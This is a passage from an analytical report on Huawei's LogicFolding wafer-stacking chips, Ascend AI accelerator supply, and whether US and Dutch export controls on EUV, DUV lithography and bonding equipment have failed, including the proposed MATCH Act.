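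Liao makes a stronger case for optimism, based on software. Two years ago, he said, the main obstacle was CUDA, the Nvidia programming platform that most AI researchers had trained on. Leading laboratories now write more of their code in newer languages that depend less on CUDA, so switching to Ascend has become easier. Xu expects many Chinese models to train on the 950DT from 2027, and Huawei says more than 40 models have already been trained from scratch on Ascend. If that trend continues, a shortage of Ascend chips will hold back Chinese laboratories more than reluctance to use them.

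Ahmad and Wagner think Chinese chips can matter strategically if they are good enough for tasks such as running AI models, even without matching TSMC's, but they also find that China is not closing the manufacturing gap. Futurum says Huawei is addressing the right bottleneck, communication, but doubts that the design tools are mature enough to extend folding across Huawei's products. An accelerator would test those tools severely because its dies are several times as large as the Kirin's.

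Huawei is among the more cautious commentators on manufacturing. In its 2025 roadmap speech, it repeated that mainland China would lag in process nodes for a "relatively long time", and presented large linked systems as the way to cope with this lag. In *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Peddie (2026) summarizes this year's announcements as faster chip releases with capacity "still short".

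Xu expects supply and demand to balance worldwide around 2029, and perhaps later in China. The Ascend 990 is due around 2030. Even if it arrives on time, whether the current shortage has eased by then will depend mainly on how many wafers and how much memory Chinese factories add in the preceding years.

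## Does LogicFolding show that the export controls on EUV have failed?

Whether the controls have failed depends on what they were meant to do. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security stated their purpose in a December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The bureau wanted to "impair the capability to produce" advanced chips in China because it was worried about AI for military use, weapons design and mass surveillance. It also wrote that it had tried to avoid disrupting ordinary commercial supply chains.

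Impairing production is a weaker aim than stopping it. If the controls had been meant to keep China from making any advanced chips, they would have failed long before LogicFolding. SMIC was already selling 7nm chips in 2022, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute paper by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres.

ASML, which makes the most important machines, is Dutch, so the US does not control their export directly. The Netherlands has blocked exports of EUV machines to China since 2019. In January 2023 it reportedly reached an informal agreement with the US and Japan to restrict some older lithography machines too, but the three governments have never published the terms. The Dutch began requiring licences for advanced DUV machines that year and widened the requirement in September 2024.

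### What the rules cover

LogicFolding needs several kinds of equipment and software, and the export controls on them vary widely. The US limits in the table come from the December 2024 rule unless another date is listed.

| Item | Main restrictions | Use in LogicFolding |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Dutch export ban since 2019; US controls on any light source below 193nm | None, so SMIC relies on multi-patterning |
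| Immersion DUV machines | Dutch licences since 2023; US limits based on resolution and alignment | Printing the finest layers of both wafers |
| Design software | US limits for advanced chips since 2022, and for multi-die chips since 2024 | Dividing a circuit between two dies |
| Tools that etch TSVs | US controls on the most capable tools | Making vertical connections through a die |
| Die bonders | Light US controls | None, since Huawei bonds whole wafers |
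| Wafer bonders | Not named in the US rule | Joining the two wafers |

Immersion machines are DUV machines with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer patterns. The US rule covers machines that can print features of 45nm or less, calculated with the Rayleigh formula and a k₁ of 0.25. For 193nm light, that means a numerical aperture of at least 1.07. A lens in air cannot have a numerical aperture above 1, so the limit separates immersion machines from the older dry ones.

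The rule then divides immersion machines by overlay, which measures how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern with one already on the wafer. This accuracy is crucial for multi-patterning. The strictest controls cover machines that align to within 1.5nm, and a second category covers those between 1.5 and 2.4nm. The bureau also restricts upgrades that raise either kind of machine's output by more than 1%.

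However, the rule largely exempts exports from allied countries that can impose their own controls. ASML therefore saw no immediate effect (van Gerven, 2024, *ASM, ASML and Nexperia not impacted by new US semicon export crackdown*), although the Dutch government could still adopt the same limits. Congress now wants to close this exemption.

Changes in US rules have hardly affected Huawei's access to design software. Ahmad and Wagner write that the US restricted software for the most advanced chips in 2022. In 2025 the US imposed much broader limits on Synopsys, Cadence and other suppliers, then lifted them less than two months later as part of a trade deal linked to rare earths. Huawei gained nothing from the reversal because it was still on a US trade blacklist.

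The 2024 rule already covers much of the software that a folded chip requires. This includes software that plans the layout of several dies in one chip and designs the dies and their package together, as well as design software for multi-patterning. Even without the blacklist, an American company would need a licence to sell this software to China.

### The gap around bonding

The controls on chipmaking equipment mainly cover the tools for making small transistors and the wires around them. LogicFolding raises density by joining two wafers that SMIC can already make, and the machine that joins them faces few restrictions.

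B. W. Yang, a Taiwanese professor, thinks export controls on bonding equipment influenced Huawei's choice of bonding method. Yang told TechSoda that the US, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control die-to-wafer bonders, whereas wafer-to-wafer bonders from Austria's EV Group are easier to obtain.

The US rule supports only half of this. It does not name wafer-to-wafer or hybrid bonders, so these machines are less restricted than lithography machines. But it also treats die bonders lightly, placing them in a category with only anti-terrorism controls, which do not by themselves require a licence for China. The entry describes bonders for "hybrid integrated circuits", an old term for circuits assembled from separate components and unrelated to hybrid bonding. The same category includes machines that make several bonds in one operation. A lawyer might argue that this covers a wafer bonder,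 but the controls would still be light.

A US-made bonder of either kind would need a licence for sale to Huawei or SMIC, because both are on the blacklist. The 2024 rule extends US authority to some foreign-made equipment for listed Chinese chip factories, but mostly exempts equipment from close partners, probably including Austria. Dutch or Japanese rules may be stricter about die-to-wafer machines, so Yang could still be right about those countries. Huawei also had a technical reason to bond whole wafers, since alignment is easier.

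The rules do affect the etching of TSV holes, because they cover tools that can quickly etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. He Tingbo gives an upper limit of 1.5µm for the width of a via, and a hole that wide would reach the ten-to-one ratio at a depth of 15µm. If Huawei thins its die to less than 15µm, it can use a less capable tool for vias of that width.

EV Group previously received an order from one of China's largest foundries for a system to be used in 3D integration and packaging, according to an undated Evertiq report. That does not show whose machine bonds the wafers of the Kirin 9050 Pro, since Naura and Piotech make bonders in China.

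Foreign machines may matter more for the finer bonds on Huawei's roadmap. EV Group (2025) listed conference work on equipment for bonding wafers at a pitch of just 100nm, including for stacking logic on logic. If Chinese toolmakers fall behind, Huawei could need access to such machines to keep to its roadmap.

### How many DUV machines has China bought?

ASML shipped 374 DUV machines worldwide in 2024, including 129 immersion machines. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 of the immersion machines, for $5 billion to $7 billion, and that China has several hundred DUV machines in total. Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that the 90 machines alone could support several million 7nm-class wafers.

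That is probably too high, but the conclusion they draw from it survives. Each machine can make at most about 2.4 million passes over a wafer per year. If a 7nm-class wafer needs 100 immersion passes, 90 machines could process about 2.2 million wafers, provided they never stopped and made nothing else. (The paper counts more than 80 lithography steps before any repeats for multi-patterning, though some of those steps can use older machines.)

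Huawei needs far fewer wafers than the 90 machines could theoretically process. Its reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million AI logic dies. In the earlier yield example, a wafer gives about 64 working dies of 400mm², so Huawei would need about 25,000 wafers. If only one die in five worked, it would need about 56,000, still less than 3% of the machines' theoretical capacity.

So a shortage of lithography machines probably doesn't limit Huawei's supply of AI chips. Many of the machines are in factories that make memory or older chips. SMIC also needs other kinds of equipment. Stopping new DUV sales would therefore have little effect on Huawei's output in the next year or two. It would matter more later, as SMIC and Hua Hong try to expand.

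### The case that the controls have failed

*Backfire* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes Huawei as more innovative than it was before the US tried to cut off its supplies, and concludes that sanctions often hurt American competitiveness more than China's. American Affairs, a US policy journal, goes further, declaring that the strategy of blocking a few critical technologies has failed. It describes Huawei as the centre of a network of about 2,000 semiconductor companies, plus some 30 organisations working on advanced lithography.

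He Tingbo also presents the restrictions as having pushed Huawei to invent. According to Caixin, she compared the company to the builders of Dujiangyan, a Chinese irrigation system more than 2,000 years old, who had to solve a huge problem with limited means.

The Kirin 9050 Pro supports this position. Outside tests confirm that it is a clear advance, and Bernstein estimates that it narrowed the gap with Apple by a year, which suggests that Huawei is catching up.

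But the gain may be hard to repeat. Huawei can go from one layer to two only once, and its roadmap shows slow gains in density until 2030. If most of the improvement came from the second layer, the gap could stop shrinking or widen again.

ITIF's argument also needs a comparison with what Huawei would have achieved without the controls. A company can become more innovative and still end up with a worse product than it would otherwise have had. Huawei used the same TSMC process as Apple in 2020, but its phone chips are now years behind Apple's. If it had kept access to TSMC, it would probably have had a 3nm-class phone chip years ago.

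Chinese state media already claimed in 2023, when Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, that "extreme suppression by the US has failed", according to CSIS, another Washington think tank. SMIC kept improving its process after that, but Huawei's phone chips remained years behind those of its competitors.

### The case that they are working

The most direct defence of the EUV ban is *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), which points out that no EUV machine has gone to China since 2019. Their earlier paper estimates that China has only 1 to 2% of the capacity of the US-led chip industry. It also cites an estimate that SMIC's 5nm process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20%.

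Ahmad and Wagner found that China is not closing the manufacturing gap, which supports the same conclusion. Some Chinese analysts are also cautious. Zhang Binlei told Caixin that LogicFolding is an engineering breakthrough but that a clever architecture cannot remove the performance gap between manufacturing generations.

Huawei's phone chip suggests that the export controls have raised its costs and limited its speed. The chip needs two wafers where a competitor's needs one, and its fastest core is still slower than Apple's from 2020.

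This is good evidence that the controls as a whole have held Huawei back, but weaker evidence that the EUV ban in particular has. Separate US restrictions cut Huawei off from TSMC, which could otherwise have made its chips with EUV machines outside China. Some of the lag also comes from Huawei's core designs. And SMIC would have needed years to master EUV even if it could have bought the machines.

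Comparing SMIC's N+3 with TSMC's N6 isolates the effect of EUV better, because the two processes have similar densities and only TSMC can use EUV. Ahmad and Wagner judge N+3 to be more expensive but do not estimate by how much.

High costs also won't limit Huawei if someone is willing to pay them. Huawei kept the price of its tri-fold phone unchanged, and the Chinese government may accept losses on AI chips that it considers strategically important. In that case, the controls would mainly reduce the number of chips Huawei makes and delay their release.

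### Should the controls go further?

Many supporters of the EUV ban think it is too narrow. In December 2025, the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, warned that China's access to older DUV machines was a greater risk than its EUV prototype, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025).

The American Enterprise Institute paper recommends that the US and its allies define restricted machines by what they can do, refuse lithography exports to the whole of China by default, and stop ASML from servicing the capable DUV machines already there. Those machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides on site.

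The first recommendation is a smaller change than it sounds, because the US rule already uses wavelength, resolution and overlay. The paper's example is a machine designed for 28nm chips that SMIC is testing for 7nm production, but the machine appears to be Chinese-made, so an export ban would not stop it.

The servicing proposal is the strongest, given how many machines China already owns. A ban on new sales leaves those machines in place, but their output would gradually fall without parts and expert repairs. Chinese engineers could take over some of the work, so the speed of that decline is uncertain.

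Congress is close to acting on both sales and servicing. The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would ban sales of the most essential equipment to all of China. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, a summary from the office of the bill's House sponsor, lists immersion DUV machines and cryogenic etching tools as the minimum the ban would cover. The bill would also tighten restrictions on every factory run by Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

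The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) directs US officials to ask allied governments to match US controls by refusing licences for exports to the listed factories and for servicing there. Allies would get 150 days to comply before the US extended its own rules to their companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that no future president could undo the controls alone, because they would be law.

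On 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that negotiators had softened the part on servicing, so that ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban. The effect would depend on how often officials grant permission.

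The Dutch government objects to the US imposing rules on Dutch companies. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the bill goes "way too far" and that he would ask the US not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). In July, Beijing had already denounced the bill and two related ones as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

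ASML argues that a ban would backfire by speeding up China's development of its own machines, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML has a financial interest in opposing a ban, since China provides about 20% of its sales this year. Its argument is still plausible, because Chinese chipmakers have more reason to accept an inferior local machine when they cannot buy a foreign one. But China has wanted an independent chip industry for decades, so it would probably keep developing these machines even if ASML could sell freely.

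Advance warning also lets Chinese companies buy equipment before controls take effect. According to the American Enterprise Institute paper, the slow tightening of Dutch rules gave them a two-year window, which they used to stockpile equipment. At the 2024 rate, China would buy another 37 immersion machines in 150 days, if ASML could deliver them that fast.

None of these proposals singles out wafer bonders, but the MATCH Act could cover them through its list of factories. The office of Ricketts (2026), one of the bill's Senate sponsors, describes it as cutting off all foreign exports, servicing and technical support to these factories. If the final law is that broad and Austria cooperates, EV Group could not sell a bonder to SMIC or Huawei. Huawei might then have another Chinese company do the bonding.

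A ban on exporting bonders to anyone in China would close that route, but it would also hurt makers of camera sensors and memory, which use wafer bonding for ordinary products. It would come too late to prevent the first folded chip. It would mainly affect the finer bonds Huawei wants by 2029, and only if Chinese toolmakers could not supply the machines themselves.

### What a phone chip cannot show about AI chips

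The US government's main concern is AI and military computing, so a phone chip is an indirect test of the controls. The Kirin 9050 Pro shows that SMIC can make phone-sized dies and that someone in China can bond them well enough for a luxury phone. AI accelerators need much larger dies and much more cooling.

Phones and AI accelerators also need different kinds of memory. Ahmad and Wagner found Samsung memory in the phones with the Kirin 9030 Pro, and memory from China's CXMT in some versions. Huawei could therefore still get ordinary phone memory from Samsung, a leading foreign supplier. AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which the US restricted in the December 2024 rule, and LogicFolding does not replace it.

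Huawei's past output of AI chips also does not prove that SMIC can supply them. The American Enterprise Institute cites reported shipments of 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025, but most used stockpiled dies made by TSMC. As that stockpile runs out, Ascend production will become a much better test of what China can make without EUV, but it will not test LogicFolding before about 2030.

### Failure or a different route?

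Huawei could sell an advanced chip whether the controls on EUV had failed or had only changed how China gets better chips. The controls will have failed if Chinese companies can make chips of similar quality, in similar numbers and at a bearable cost, about as soon as they could have with EUV. They will only have changed the method if China still gets better chips, but later, in smaller numbers or at a much higher cost. Ahmad and Wagner take the second view, writing that the controls "changed China's optimization problem rather than ending it."

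Several developments over the next few years could help to tell the two apart.

| What to watch | Points to failure | Points to a costlier route |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin chips of 2027 and 2028 | The gap with Apple keeps shrinking by about a year per generation | The gap stops shrinking after the gain from the second layer |
| Phones with folded chips | Huawei uses them in mid-priced phones | They stay in the most expensive models |
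| Ascend chips with SMIC dies | Supply catches up with Chinese demand | Huawei keeps rationing them after the worldwide shortage ends |
| Bonds 720nm apart | Huawei has them in 2029, made with Chinese machines | They arrive late or depend on foreign machines |
| Chinese work on EUV | Chipmakers lose interest because they can manage without it | China keeps spending heavily on it |

The Ascend chips matter most because they are closest to the purpose of the controls. Their production numbers are hard to interpret, since either memory or logic can limit output. Outsiders would need to know how many good dies SMIC makes as well as how many accelerators Huawei ships.

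The spread of SMIC's processes to other companies could also weaken the export controls, even if SMIC's own technology stopped improving. Ahmad and Wagner warn that sanctions on SMIC alone become less effective once other factories have its manufacturing knowledge.

China is still trying to build its own EUV machine, which is some evidence that stacking wafers is not a full substitute for EUV. If it were, China would have much less reason to pursue such a difficult and expensive project.
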